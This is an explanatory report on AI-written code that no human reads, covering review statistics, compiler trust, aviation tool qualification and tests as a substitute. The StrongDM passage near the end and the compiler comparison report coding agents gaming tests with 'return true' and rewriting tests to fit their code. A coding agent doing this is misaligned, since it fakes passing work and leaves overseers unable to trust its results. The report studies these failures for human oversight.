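# Software that no human reads: how it can be verified, secured, repaired and audited

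## What is unread software, and how much of it is there?

Unread code is source code in real use that no person has read through. It used to be rare because, apart from the output of specialised code generators, people typed almost all source code by hand, so each line had been read at least by its author. Coding agents, which are AI models that run in a loop with tools, can write, run and change code by themselves, so new code no longer necessarily has a human reader. An agent can produce more code in an hour than a careful reader gets through in a day. Google and Anthropic now attribute most of their new code to AI, but they publish much less about how much of it anyone still reads.

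### From a request to a running program

*Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) uses a small, ordinary change as its example. A company wants to limit how often outside programs can submit orders to its server, so an employee opens a ticket titled "Rate limit POST /api/orders". That title is the beginning of a specification, a statement of what the program must do. A full specification would also state how many orders per minute the server should accept, whether the limit applies to each customer or to all of them together, and what a refused customer should see. The author of the code decides whatever the specification leaves open.

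A developer hands the ticket to a coding agent. The agent opens the company's programming guidelines and the existing files, then edits the source code, the text that programmers write and read, in a language such as Python. A processor cannot execute this text directly. For many languages, a compiler translates it into machine instructions, called compiled code, which hardly anyone looks at. For Python and some others, an interpreter does the equivalent work while the program runs. The agent writes a "token bucket", a counter that each order draws down and that refills at a steady rate. It could instead have added a dependency, which is outside code that a program includes or relies on. A few lines calling a published rate-limiting package might have been enough, and they would have brought in code that nobody at the company had written or, probably, looked at.

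The next step is to test the code, which means running it on a chosen input and comparing the result with the expected one. For example, a test might send 101 orders when the limit is 100 and check that the server refuses the last one. An agent can run the tests itself and edit the code again when one fails. The finished work is saved as a commit, a recorded set of changes. In Kainan and Hershman's illustration, three agent sessions lead to the commit in under twenty minutes.

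The developer then proposes adding the commit to the main copy of the code, usually through a pull request, a page that shows the added and deleted lines (the "diff"). During code review, someone other than the author inspects the change before the team accepts it. A team can protect the main copy so that nobody can merge a change without an approval or a passed automatic check. After the merge, deployment puts the new version on the machines that serve customers.

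No step on this route requires anyone to read the code. The developer can accept the agent's work based on the tests alone. A reviewer can approve a change without opening the diff, and the system records the same approval either way. The sample record that Kainan and Hershman print lists one person as both the owner of the change and its reviewer. That is consistent with review by "someone other than the author" if the agent is the author, but then the only human check comes from the person responsible for the work.

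### Four conditions that people often confuse

Arguments about AI-written software often conflate four claims: that no human wrote the code, that no human reviewed it, that no human in the organisation understands it, and that no human could follow it. Some of these can be true while others are false. When a developer has an agent write a function and then studies each line, no human wrote the code, but a human has read and understood it. A programmer who works alone and ships without a second opinion produces unreviewed code, but has read it while writing it. A payroll system whose programmers have all retired may have been carefully reviewed when it was written, and a patient newcomer could still learn it, even though nobody at the firm understands it now.

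Unread code is code that no human wrote or has read. Code that someone approved without looking at it still counts as unread. Code can be unread whether or not a person could understand it, and much of it is probably quite dull and easy to follow.

The remedies differ too. A team with too few reviewers can add some or slow down. A team that has lost its understanding of the code can assign people to study it. If people cannot follow the code at all, more reading time won't help, and assurance has to come from another source.

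### What the published figures measure

Anthropic's Claude models wrote over 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026, according to its S-1/A filing. An S-1/A is an amended version of the registration statement that a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. The figure covers one month's contributions, so it does not give Claude's share of all the software Anthropic runs. It also does not measure how many of those contributions engineers read.

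According to the filing, the code contributed per engineer per day in the third quarter of 2026 exceeded 45 times the 2024 average. An engineer who spent half an hour a day reading changes in 2024 would need more than 22 hours a day to give 45 times as much code the same attention. Some of the extra code may be tests, mechanical rewrites or wordiness, which a reader can skim, so the arithmetic does not prove that any particular change went unread, but it makes it very unlikely that engineers read everything carefully. The engineer Addy Osmani (2026) had already drawn that conclusion from a much smaller multiple in *The Code Nobody Reads*. He wrote that "Nobody reads eight times as much code carefully", referring to the second quarter of 2026, when a typical engineer at Anthropic merged roughly eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

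In *Cloud Next '26*, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), wrote in April that 75% of all new code at the company was "AI-generated and approved by engineers", up from 50% the previous autumn. Approval lets a change through, but Pichai does not describe how closely engineers look at the code before they approve it. The Decoder's news report on the announcement, *75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*, described the code as "reviewed" by human developers, although Pichai had written only that they approved it. Code that a person wrote has had a reader, so the unread share of Google's new code is somewhere between zero and 75%.

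The company figures also cannot show a trend across the industry. Kainan and Hershman compare Google's number with a 2025 remark by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, that AI had written 20% to 30% of the code in some of the company's repositories, and they caution that "these are not the same measurements". Google's number covers new code across the whole company, while Nadella's covers all the code in selected projects.

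Survey data reflect practice more closely but have their own weaknesses. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reported in November on a survey by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers. The respondents were 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom finished the questionnaire. Forty-seven per cent said that their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. Only 14% reported clearly defined and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code, and 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI code review and has an obvious interest in review capacity being seen as a bottleneck. The 47% figure also doesn't show how much code goes unread, because an organisation can rely on an agent's review and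 still have a person read the change.

In the same survey, only 26% of respondents were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. The other 74% will include people who were fairly confident, and confidence is a poor measure of comprehension. Still, the result fits with a separate survey that the research firm Coleman Parkes ran for Undo, which sells fault-tracing software. According to InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026), agents had sped up the writing of code and moved the main bottleneck to debugging, comprehension and maintenance.

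InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude writes roughly 90% of the code for Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, and that the team openly says nobody keeps a complete mental model of it. This is a weaker admission than it may seem. Large programs were too big for one person to understand fully long before AI, and a team can lack a complete model while each part has someone who knows it well. It would be more telling to know whether each part of Claude Code has such a person.

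About code that no human could follow there are no prevalence figures, only a way of thinking about the problem and one related measurement. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define the verifiability of an agent's work as the expected agreement between a person's verdict on the output and the true verdict:

V(H, C) = E[ A(s, y*) ]

Here H is the human, C the coding agent, s the human's judgement of an output, y* the correct judgement, and A a score for how well the two agree, such as accuracy. The average runs over outputs and the intentions behind them. By this definition, code is impossible for humans to follow if their judgements of it are no better than guesses. Wang and colleagues have not measured V for real projects, but they found that agents' fixes are consistently longer than the reference fixes in SWE-bench Verified, a standard collection of real programming problems,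 even where the agents' success rates are high. Longer fixes take more effort to check but are still far from impossible to check.

### How developers supervise their agents

The most detailed study of supervision, *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (Huang, Reyna and colleagues, 2025), suggests that developers do a good deal of reading. "Vibing", or vibe coding, means trusting the AI's output without careful review. Between August and October 2025, the researchers watched 13 developers each work with agents for 45 minutes on tasks of their own choosing, interviewed them afterwards, and surveyed another 99. All the developers had at least three years of professional experience.

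Nine of the 13 (69%) carefully reviewed every change the agent made, and all nine were working within their own field. Three others, all working in unfamiliar areas, did not necessarily read the code. They watched the agent's decisions and the program's behaviour, rejected packages the agent tried to install, or stepped through faults with a debugger. Reading code is slowest in unfamiliar areas, and readers are also least likely to notice mistakes there. The thirteenth wrote the code himself and used the agent to explain an unfamiliar system. The sample is too small to show more than a pattern to look for elsewhere.

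The developers also kept the work in small pieces. Two of them had plans of about seventy steps but never let the agent carry out more than six at a time. In the survey, respondents said they modified the agent's code about half the time on average, and 50 of the 99 said they set the architecture and requirements themselves. No respondent said that agents were suited to fully autonomous work.

The 69% figure comes from nine people, whom the researchers found mostly through their own networks and who knew they were being watched. The survey reached 4,141 GitHub users with an interest in AI projects, of whom 249 replied. That selection favours enthusiasts, who might be expected to be less careful, so their caution is more striking. The larger problem is the study's age. Huang and colleagues, who revised their paper in August 2026, acknowledge that tools have improved since the study and may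 have reduced the need for line-by-line review, although they expect human supervision to remain necessary.

Accounts from 2026 suggest that the habit of reviewing code has weakened, at least among people close to the AI companies. Osmani, who discloses that he helps build a coding tool, used to advise developers to review every line of generated code, but withdrew that advice in September. He writes that people where he works no longer read every line carefully, but that nearly every change gets an automated review, and a person still approves the merge and decides how closely to look. He also describes a newly hired engineer at a big company whose post about spending the day pressing enter on code that nobody reads drew more than eight million views. StrongDM, a security software company, has banned human review.

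Permission prompts, the questions an agent asks before it takes an action, are also going unread. In a conversation that Simon Willison published on his weblog, an Anthropic employee recalled reading these prompts when he first used Claude Code, but said that now "I don't even remember pressing yes and allow." In Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org*, the Claude Code team says that verification, code review and security have replaced writing code as the bottlenecks.

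These reports come from people who make or sell the tools, and they describe unusually well-equipped teams. None gives a figure for how much code goes unread. They show that some professional teams now merge code without a careful human reading and consider this normal, but we can't infer from them how common this is at banks or hospitals.

### What a substitute for reading has to deliver

Suppose nobody reads the rate limiter before it goes live. The company still needs the server to behave correctly, which means accepting the hundredth order and refusing the next, even in situations the ticket didn't cover, such as two servers sharing the load. It also needs security, because an attacker will look for inputs that no ordinary customer sends and may try to get round the limit by posing as a thousand different customers.

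Eventually the limiter will also block someone it should let through. A person or a tool then has to find the fault and fix it without breaking something else, even if nobody remembers how the code works. A customer who lost orders, or an auditor, will also want to know who accepted the change. Kainan and Hershman write that an agent's session ends "leaving no colleague to ask". Osmani is willing to stop reading code, but holds that every change still needs a person who owns the decision to ship it. A substitute for reading can do well on one of these counts and badly on another. For example, a passing test is evidence about behaviour but doesn't identify who is responsible for the change.

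## What did human code review catch, and what else was it for?

Any substitute for human code review will be compared with how well that review worked. Everyday review probably found only a minority of the faults in the code, and most of what reviewers wrote was about things other than faults.

### What reviewers wrote about at Microsoft

In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird (2013) studied review at Microsoft, where over 40,000 developers had used the same review tool. They watched 17 developers carry out reviews, interviewed them, and surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers. They also drew 200 discussion threads at random from the tool's records and sorted the 570 comments in them by subject.

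The programmers most often gave finding defects as their main reason for reviewing (44%). But only 78 of the comments (14%) were about defects, making them the fourth most common subject out of nine. Most of the 78 pointed out small logic errors, such as a wrong condition in an "if" statement, and five were about security. The largest group, 165 comments (29%), suggested improvements unrelated to correctness, such as making code clearer or removing unused parts. Questions and answers about the purpose of a change came second.

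Osmani concludes from the 14% that "Review was never mostly about bugs". Most of the comments were indeed about other things, but one comment that prevents a data leak can matter more than fifty about variable names. The 14% is also not a detection rate, because Bacchelli and Bird counted what reviewers said and not how many faults they missed. They sampled only threads with at least two comments, which excludes every change approved without comment.

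They attribute the low number to reviewers often not understanding the change well enough. Programmers rated finding defects as the goal that required the most understanding, and 91% said that unfamiliar files took them longer to review. Reviewers often went to ask the author in person, but there may be nobody to ask when the author is a coding agent. Review also spread knowledge through the team, which managers and programmers valued, although only 12 comments explicitly shared knowledge.

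### The older inspection figures

A step's detection rate is the share of the faults present at that step that it finds. LeadDev's *Shipping faster, thinking less?* (2026) cites 2008 research by Capers Jones, a consultant who collects data on software quality, in which formal inspections found 60–65% of latent defects and most forms of testing found around 30%. Jones's *Estimating Software Costs, 2nd Edition* (2007) gives much the same ratio.

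LeadDev quotes these figures in support of ordinary peer review, but they describe formal inspection, a much slower process that Michael Fagan and his colleagues at IBM developed in the 1970s. In a formal inspection, a group goes through the code line by line in long meetings. Few companies kept this up, because it took too much time and everyone had to attend at once. Today a reviewer usually works alone, between other tasks, looking at the diff and typing comments into a tool.

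The textbook *Code Complete* has separate figures for the two practices in a table partly based on Jones's work, which the web page *defect detection* reproduces:

| Step | Lowest rate | Most common rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer checks own code by reading it | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Informal code review | 20% | 25% | 35% |
| Formal code inspection | 45% | 60% | 70% |
| Unit test (a test of one small part) | 15% | 30% | 50% |

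Code that no one reads misses the programmer's own check as well as the review. Suppose a program starts with 1,000 faults and each step catches its most common share of the faults that reach it. The programmer's check leaves 600 faults, informal review then leaves 450, and unit tests leave 315. With unit tests alone, 700 remain. These figures are only a rough guide, because they assume that the steps work independently and that an agent's first draft has as many faults as a person's.

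These rates are unreliable because calculating them requires an estimate of the total number of faults, including those nobody found. *Software Defect Origins and Removal Methods*, by Jones, credits the best methods used before testing, including formal inspection, with catching more than 85% of faults. A critic writing on DevelopSense bought three of Jones's books to trace the source of his estimates of the total. The gap between slow inspection and quick review is plausible, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

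### Why generated code may be harder to check

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system more than it deserves and to check less as a result. It leads people to accept wrong suggestions (errors of commission) and to overlook what the system failed to deal with, such as a missing test (errors of omission).

Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, argues that generated code makes this worse. Human programmers make many kinds of mistakes, from slips and overload to misread requirements, and a reviewer who thinks differently has a good chance of noticing them. A language model produces the most probable next piece of text, so its faulty code tends to look like correct code. Spinellis adds that programmers working without AI have to understand a program to change it successfully. Nothing similar tests whether the reviewer of a generated change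 has understood it, and people are poor judges of their own understanding.

If he is right, reviewers should miss faults while feeling confident, and beginners should do worst. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026) reports an experiment that bears on both predictions. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each used a coding agent to complete six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the supplied checks in two, and contained a silent defect in the other two, where it was wrong but passed the checks. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

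Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at four or five out of five. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did some checking beyond what the study required, so laziness doesn't explain most of the failures. But in 23 of those 65, the checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example. One program ignored refunds when it added up a customer's charges. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the fault, because the balance should have been zero. In five cases, participants produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it.

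So the experiment supports both predictions. It does not show that an AI's faults are harder to spot than a person's, because the researchers planted the defects themselves and had no human-written code for comparison. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) summarises work by Zhong and colleagues that did compare the two. Across 278,790 review conversations, AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds of review than human-written code. This may be because it is harder to judge, because it contains more faults, or because reviewers are more suspicious of it.

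### What developers say they do

In November, *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (Latif, Raihan and colleagues, 2026) reported on a survey of 116 people in Bangladesh, mostly software engineers, and on observations of another 14 developers building a small application. Only 25% of the survey respondents said they thoroughly read every line of generated code before running it. Another 45% said they read it but expected to miss subtle errors, and 30% said they skimmed it or ran it straight away. Huang and colleagues saw much more diligence among the developers they watched in 2025.

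Almost all respondents (99.1%) had at some point accepted AI code that later turned out to have a subtle bug, though most programmers could probably say the same about a colleague's code. Respondents who read code more carefully reported accepting buggy code less often (a rank correlation of −0.53, on a scale where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). They were also less likely to accept code because it "looks right" (−0.68). Both results are self-reported, and conscientious people may give more favorable answers to every question.

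Developers also accepted bad code for reasons other than automation bias. One developer whom Latif and colleagues watched doubted the agent's output but kept it because he had already paid for the tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, July 2026) covers many more people, but only what they write. It analyses 3,100 blog articles and Reddit threads drawn at random from a larger collection. A language model labelled the passages, and the researchers used the labels to build a theory with 26 factors and 67 relationships between them. In the theory, a heavier load makes reviewers look less closely, polished code makes them less wary, and suspicion of AI makes them read more carefully. The researchers present all of this as hypotheses to test. The documents show that many practitioners share Spinellis's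 worry, but their agreement is not independent evidence that he is right.

Data from GitHub, the main site for hosting code, conflict on whether human review is getting weaker. Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of agents' merged changes with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, the same share as for human-written changes. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' changes during 2025. Approvals rose from 28% in the earliest tenth of each person's reviews to 42% in the latest tenth, while comments on specific lines fell by 22%. The agents' code may have improved, but Yu and colleagues did not measure whether it had.

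Both findings can be true, because one concerns whether anybody reviewed a change and the other concerns how closely they looked. Even the first is hard to measure. In Agarwal and colleagues' data, 40% of agents' changes were examined only by the developer who had set the agent to work, compared with 21.5% for human-written changes. Whether agents' changes get more or less independent review than human ones depends on whether that developer counts as a reviewer. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) report in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* that people's comments on agents' changes are more often instructions to the agent, so a long discussion does not prove that anyone evaluated the code.

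### How many hours would careful reading take?

Agarwal and colleagues quote a practitioner who says a careful review takes 45 minutes. At that pace, if ten engineers each merge four changes a week and one colleague reads each change, the team would spend 30 hours a week on review, or three hours per engineer.

Now suppose the team's output grows eightfold, as Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports for the company's engineers. Careful reading then takes 240 hours a week, or 24 hours per engineer, which is most of a 40-hour week. If each engineer still read for only three hours a week, code that used to get 45 minutes would get less than six.

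The answer changes if review is faster. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants averaged 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught the silent defect. At that rate, reviewing the larger output would take about 58 hours a week, or just under six per engineer. However, each of those tasks involved a single short function, and changes to real products are often much bigger.

Reviewers can fall behind long before output grows eightfold. Honeycomb, which sells software-monitoring tools, had about twice as many pull requests as a year earlier but only 40% more engineers, so pull requests per engineer rose by roughly 43%. The company has promised its auditors that a person will review every change, and LeadDev reports a "massive backlog". Liz Fong-Jones, a technical fellow there, says that people who review code all day get tired and start approving everything.

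### Protect reading, or accept that it was failing?

Some people conclude from this that teams must protect the time and skill that reading requires. The high rates for formal inspection support this view, as does the link between careful reading and fewer accepted bugs in Latif and colleagues' survey. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first three tasks and 51% in the next three, after they had seen their results, so people can improve. They also spent nearly twice as long on tasks where they caught the defect as on those where they missed it, but the extra time includes fixing the defect, which makes this weaker evidence for protecting reading time.

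Others conclude that human code review was already failing. They can point to the 25% rate for informal review and to the 61% of silent defects that participants missed under observation. Anthropic has estimated that its automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past claude.ai incidents. All of those bugs had reached customers despite the checks in place at the time.

The strongest evidence that human review stopped few serious faults comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at a software company that set out to double its output with AI. The number of changes per reviewer doubled, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. Yet developers reversed changes, or fixed them after merging, at about the same rates as before. Those rates should have risen if human reviewers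 had been stopping many serious faults. But automated review was expanding at the same time and may have made up the difference, and neither rate counts faults that nobody has noticed yet.

On balance, human review is worth protecting where the reviewer reads slowly and knows the code, but the case for quick approval of every change is weak. A company that requires a person to approve each merge but allows six minutes for it gets something close to quick approval. An automated check that found a quarter of the faults would match informal review at finding faults, but it would not get anyone to explain why a change was needed, which was the second most common subject in the Microsoft threads.

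## Why is unread compiler output trusted, and does the reason carry over?

The best argument for not reading AI-written code is that programmers stopped reading machine code decades ago and software did not collapse. Early programmers wrote machine instructions by hand. IBM's FORTRAN compiler, introduced in 1957, translated formulas into those instructions automatically, and today hardly any programmers read compiler output. On this view, a coding agent is another translator, but it starts from English instead of C.

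Ferris and Bonilla (2026) take this precedent seriously in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, although they warn that coding agents are not compilers. They list the methods that took over as checking every instruction became impractical: correctness proofs (1967), standard test programs (1973), validation of individual translations (1998), verified compilers (2009) and random testing (2011). But the 1967 proof came ten years after FORTRAN and covered only arithmetic expressions, so programmers must have trusted compilers long before most of these methods existed.

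### What earned the trust

People trust unread compiler output partly because a compiler starts from a text with an exact meaning. The definition of C settles whether 1 is greater than 255, so nobody can blame a wrong answer on a misunderstanding. Programmers also still read that text, which has the same meaning as the output they don't read.

Translation is also repeatable. The same source code, compiler version and settings normally produce the same instructions, so a programmer who finds a fault can reproduce and report it, and the repair helps everyone who uses that compiler. Conformance suites, collections of test programs with known correct results, let people check whether a compiler follows the language standard.

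Compilers also have a great many users. In *The Future of Compiler Correctness*, Regehr argues that the most important testing is years of use on real projects. He adds that no compiler is correct, and that developers need a good idea of where theirs goes wrong. Developers on large projects for embedded devices commonly switch off optimisation (the compiler's attempts to make code faster) for a few modules, or rewrite arithmetic that the compiler gets wrong.

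### How many bugs compilers had

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) tests this trust with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. A test script compiles each program with several compilers and compares the results, a method known as differential testing. The 1999 C standard has 191 kinds of "undefined" behaviour and 52 kinds of "unspecified" behaviour, where the meaning of the code is partly or wholly open. Csmith avoids them so that each program has a single correct result.

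Over three years the researchers reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs in 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two widely used open-source compilers. GCC's developers gave 25 of the 79 their highest priority, which blocks a release. All 11 compilers crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. Code compiled by one version of GCC treated 1 as greater than 255. The compilers' own fixed test suites had missed these bugs, so passing such a suite was weaker evidence of correctness than people had assumed.

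Wrong code was still rare. When the researchers ran a million random programs through successive versions of both compilers, the newest GCC produced wrong code in 0.0054% of cases, about one in 18,500, and the newest LLVM in 0.0002%. Neither figure is a failure rate for real software, because both versions already contained fixes for bugs that Csmith had found, and random programs differ from ordinary ones. A comparable rate for coding agents would be hard to measure, because it would require many ordinary-language requests that each have only one correct result.

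The eleventh compiler was CompCert, which has a machine-checked proof that its main stages preserve the meaning of the program. Yang and colleagues found six wrong-code bugs in its front end, which interprets the source text and which the proof did not then cover. Two more bugs arose because the formal description of the PowerPC processor omitted the size limit on a number in one instruction. CompCert therefore sometimes produced a number that was too big, which the next tool in the chain caught. They found no bugs in the middle stages, where GCC had 49 of its 79. By early 2011 they could find no wrong-code errors in CompCert's development version, after about six years of processor time. CompCert's main developer had by then extended the proof to part of the front end, partly in response to their reports.

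A faulty compiler can also undermine proofs about source code, even the proof of the seL4 operating-system kernel. Random testing is designed to find accidental bugs, not sabotage such as Ken Thompson's altered compiler, which inserted a back door.

### Proving one translation at a time

To verify a compiler, its developers need a proof that covers every program anyone might give it. If S is a source program and C(S) is the compiled result, they must prove:

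for every S, C(S) behaves as S does

Translation validation requires much less. A validator tries to prove that one particular source program S matches its compiled output C(S). If it succeeds, bugs elsewhere in the compiler no longer matter for this program. If it fails, the developer can reject the output or investigate. The validator itself has to be correct, but a compiler upgrade does not invalidate it as it would a proof about the compiler.

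Yang and colleagues thought that such tools could make verified compilers largely unnecessary. They did not expect the tools to handle very large programs soon, and suggested splitting programs into parts. A current example is the verifier in *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026). It checks C code that a generator produces from Copilot, a language for monitoring systems as they run (unrelated to GitHub's coding assistant). Bisimulation means showing that two programs stay in matching states at each step. The generator's recorded faults include producing C code that read outside a buffer's bounds.

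### When aviation lets generated code go unread

Xavier Leroy, the main author of CompCert, says in his *Milner award lecture* that fly-by-wire software runs to between 100,000 and a million lines of C, and that tools generate most of it from models in Scade or Simulink. Engineers draw control laws as block diagrams in these models.

DO-178C, the industry's guidance for airborne software, sets out objectives, activities and the evidence that developers must produce, according to *AC 20-115D* from the FAA, the US aviation regulator. Some objectives concern the source code, such as whether it matches the detailed design and follows the coding standard. A companion document, DO-330, covers tools. *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* (Pothon, 2013) explains that developers who use a "qualified" code generator can claim credit for six source-code objectives because the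 generator is qualified. They must still analyse the generated code's worst-case running time and memory use, and confirm that the generator has processed every input file. They must also check the diagram from which the code is generated, because the generator will reproduce any errors in it.

To qualify a code generator, its developers must write down every rule it uses to turn a model into code, verify that the rules are correct, and test that the tool follows them. They must also specify what the tool does when something goes wrong, so that it does not produce bad code. Approval covers use on one specific system, and the tool can be reused without further work only if the version, requirements and environment are the same. At the strictest of the five qualification levels, the testing is close to what the most critical flight software gets, according to Rapita Systems, which sells verification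 tools.

An FAA study that drew on industry surveys from 2002 to 2004 found only a few commercial generators that had got through this process. Those generators wrote very simple code, mostly a sequence of calls to a hand-written and fully verified library, and produced no code after a failure. The study also notes that developers in aviation, the field with the most formal rules for trusting tools, do not qualify their compilers. They do not simply assume that the compiler is right, either. They keep the generated code simple and compile it with the same settings as hand-written code that they have fully tested.

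A language model cannot meet the DO-330 requirements as written, because nobody can list the rules by which it turns a request into code. Osmani gives a different reason, that a model "doesn't reliably give the same answer twice". Under the older DO-178B, only deterministic tools could qualify, meaning those that give the same output for the same input in the same environment. The FAA later accepted varying output if the developer could show that every variation was correct, but kept the strict rule for tools that affect the final executable program. The FAA's *Order 8110.49A* has since dropped the chapters that contained this interpretation.

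Repeatability is probably easier to achieve than predictability. An engineer could freeze a model and remove the randomness, so that the same wording always produced the same code. There would still be no rule for predicting how a slightly different wording would change the code.

Rules for AI tools are being developed. ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026) lists a draft international standard, ISO 22440, which has an appendix on qualifying AI tools. It also lists an aviation standard, ED-324, which is due at the end of 2026.

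### Four differences between agents and compilers

Ambiguity is the most serious difference. The ticket for the rate limiter, for example, left open whether all customers share one limit. C has gaps too, and they have caused harm. Yang and colleagues describe how a routine cleanup of Google's Native Client, which was meant to isolate untrusted programs, introduced an expression that C leaves undefined, and the compiler turned a safety check into an instruction that does nothing. But a careful programmer or a tool can avoid C's gaps because the standard lists them, whereas nobody can make such a list for English. A manager who reads only the ticket has left the agent to decide everything else, while a programmer who ignores the compiled code has at least read the source.

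Code written by an agent lacks the evidence that a compiler gains from shared use. Ten thousand companies that compile with GCC are all testing the same translation rules. If the same companies ask an agent for a rate limiter, they may get ten thousand different programs, each tested only by one company's customers. This loss of evidence matters more than the fact that the same request can produce different code. Two compilers also produce different instructions from the same program, and people accept this as long as the results behave alike. Once a team has saved an agent's code, that code stays the same.

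Unlike a compiler, which cannot rewrite its conformance suite, a coding agent can also edit its own tests. Companies can largely remove this difference by denying the agent permission to change the tests. DO-330 already covers a similar case. Developers who use a qualified tool to check the output of an unqualified one must consider whether the unqualified tool could interfere with the checker and whether a single error could affect both.

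Keeping agents away from the checks does not make the checks good, however, because they can mislead without any tampering. Ferris and Bonilla studied a healthcare platform whose operator had no formal software training and relied on agents to write and review the code. Several monitors confirmed that steps in the backup process had run, but not that a usable backup existed. One report calculated its pass rate only from checks that had returned a result, so it ignored missing checks. Another monitor classified long-running work as a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted operations. The reviewing agents also came from the same model family as the agent that wrote the code, so they may have had the same blind spots. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output.

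Compilers change between versions, as models do. In the million-program experiment, LLVM's rate of wrong code rose from 0.17% in version 2.2 to 7.5% in version 2.4. But a team that dislikes a new compiler can stay on the old one for years. A company that rents a model over the internet can lose the old version when the supplier withdraws it, and much of what its engineers had learned about that model's mistakes may no longer apply. Models that a company can download and keep do not have this problem.

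### Can the check attach to the code instead?

Defenders of unread code can reply that none of this matters if each piece of code passes its own check, as in translation validation. EASA, the European regulator, partly agrees. In a paper for a 2026 aviation conference, it wrote that AI tools may not need qualification if their outputs are "fully and independently verified". It added that if people rely on the output in safety-related work without such verification, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. AdaCore's *AI Code Generation for Safety-Critical Software* advertises a product that applies the same principle by combining AI-written code with formal proofs in the programming language SPARK.

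This reply handles varying output and changing models well, because a sound check on today's code holds whichever model wrote it. It is most convincing when an exact reference already exists. If an agent rewrites a slow function to make it faster, the old function can serve as S, and a validator can try to prove that the new one behaves the same way. A new feature has no such reference, so somebody has to state what the code must do, precisely enough for a machine to check, and somebody should read that statement carefully. People then read the statement instead of the code, much as Scade engineers read diagrams.

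### Osmani's two costs

Osmani expects every industry to stop reading most of its code line by line once it has another good reason to trust it. In his September 2026 essay he claims that two costs set the pace: what it takes to check unread work, and what it takes to reverse a failure that gets past the checks. He gives no formula, but a simple one follows if reading comes on top of the other checks. Reading a change pays for itself if it lowers the probability of a missed failure by more than

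(cost of reading) / (cost of the failure)

Anyone can check a web page of a shop's opening hours by opening it, and the shop can restore the previous version within minutes. If reading the code costs $100 and fixing a broken page costs $500, reading has to lower the chance of a failure by at least 20 percentage points to be worth the money. That seems unlikely for such a simple page.

Ward (2026), in *The last reader*, extends this reasoning to product software in general. He no longer reads code, and says that when something breaks, you "fail fast and fix it", with an agent making the repair and adding the missing check. But if the web page also collects customers' addresses, restoring the old version won't get back data that has already leaked. Ward answers that human reading doesn't reliably prevent breaches either. His example is a group of flaws in PHP, a programming language common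 on websites, that went unfixed for more than a decade until researchers using AI models turned them into working attacks in 2026.

The example shows that reading can fail. But a PHP developer had found signs of one of the flaws in 2024, and the work stalled because other issues took priority and the team could not agree on a fix. Part of the failure was therefore in following up, which faster reading by machines might not have prevented. Ward says the case does not prove that agents alone would have caught the flaws, and calls his view a bet.

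A flight controller is at the other extreme, because nobody can undo a crash. If a failure costs $1 billion, $100 of reading pays for itself if it lowers the probability of failure by one in ten million. Even so, most flight software is already generated C, and where the generator is qualified, much of the usual source-code review is unnecessary. The high cost of failure led the industry to spend heavily on checking. Pothon explains that qualification makes this affordable because developers can do some of the work once for the tool instead of repeating it for every version of the software.

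Code from a language model gets no such saving, because each change needs a full set of checks. How quickly it is adopted for flight controllers depends mostly on how far the work of repeating those checks can be reduced. In the meantime, an agent could draft the block diagram instead of the C. Engineers would read and test the diagram, and a qualified generator would translate it into C.

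## How far can tests replace reading?

Teams that stop reading code usually rely on tests, which can reveal a fault even if nobody knows how the code works. Tests can replace reading for finding many ordinary faults, but they cannot show that failures are extremely rare. Random tests will also almost never find a fault that somebody hid on purpose.

### StrongDM's software factory

StrongDM sells security software that controls which of a company's systems each employee can access. In July 2025, three of its engineers set out to build software without writing any code by hand. One of them published their two rules the following February in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026): humans must not write the code, and they must not review it. People specify what the software should do and which situations it must handle, and coding agents do the rest.

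The team made little progress until it added tests, and then the agents began to take shortcuts. McCarthy's example is the line "return true", which makes a function always answer yes. Such a function would pass a test that checks whether an administrator may open a server, but it would also let in everyone else. Agents could also rewrite a test to match the code if both were in the same place.

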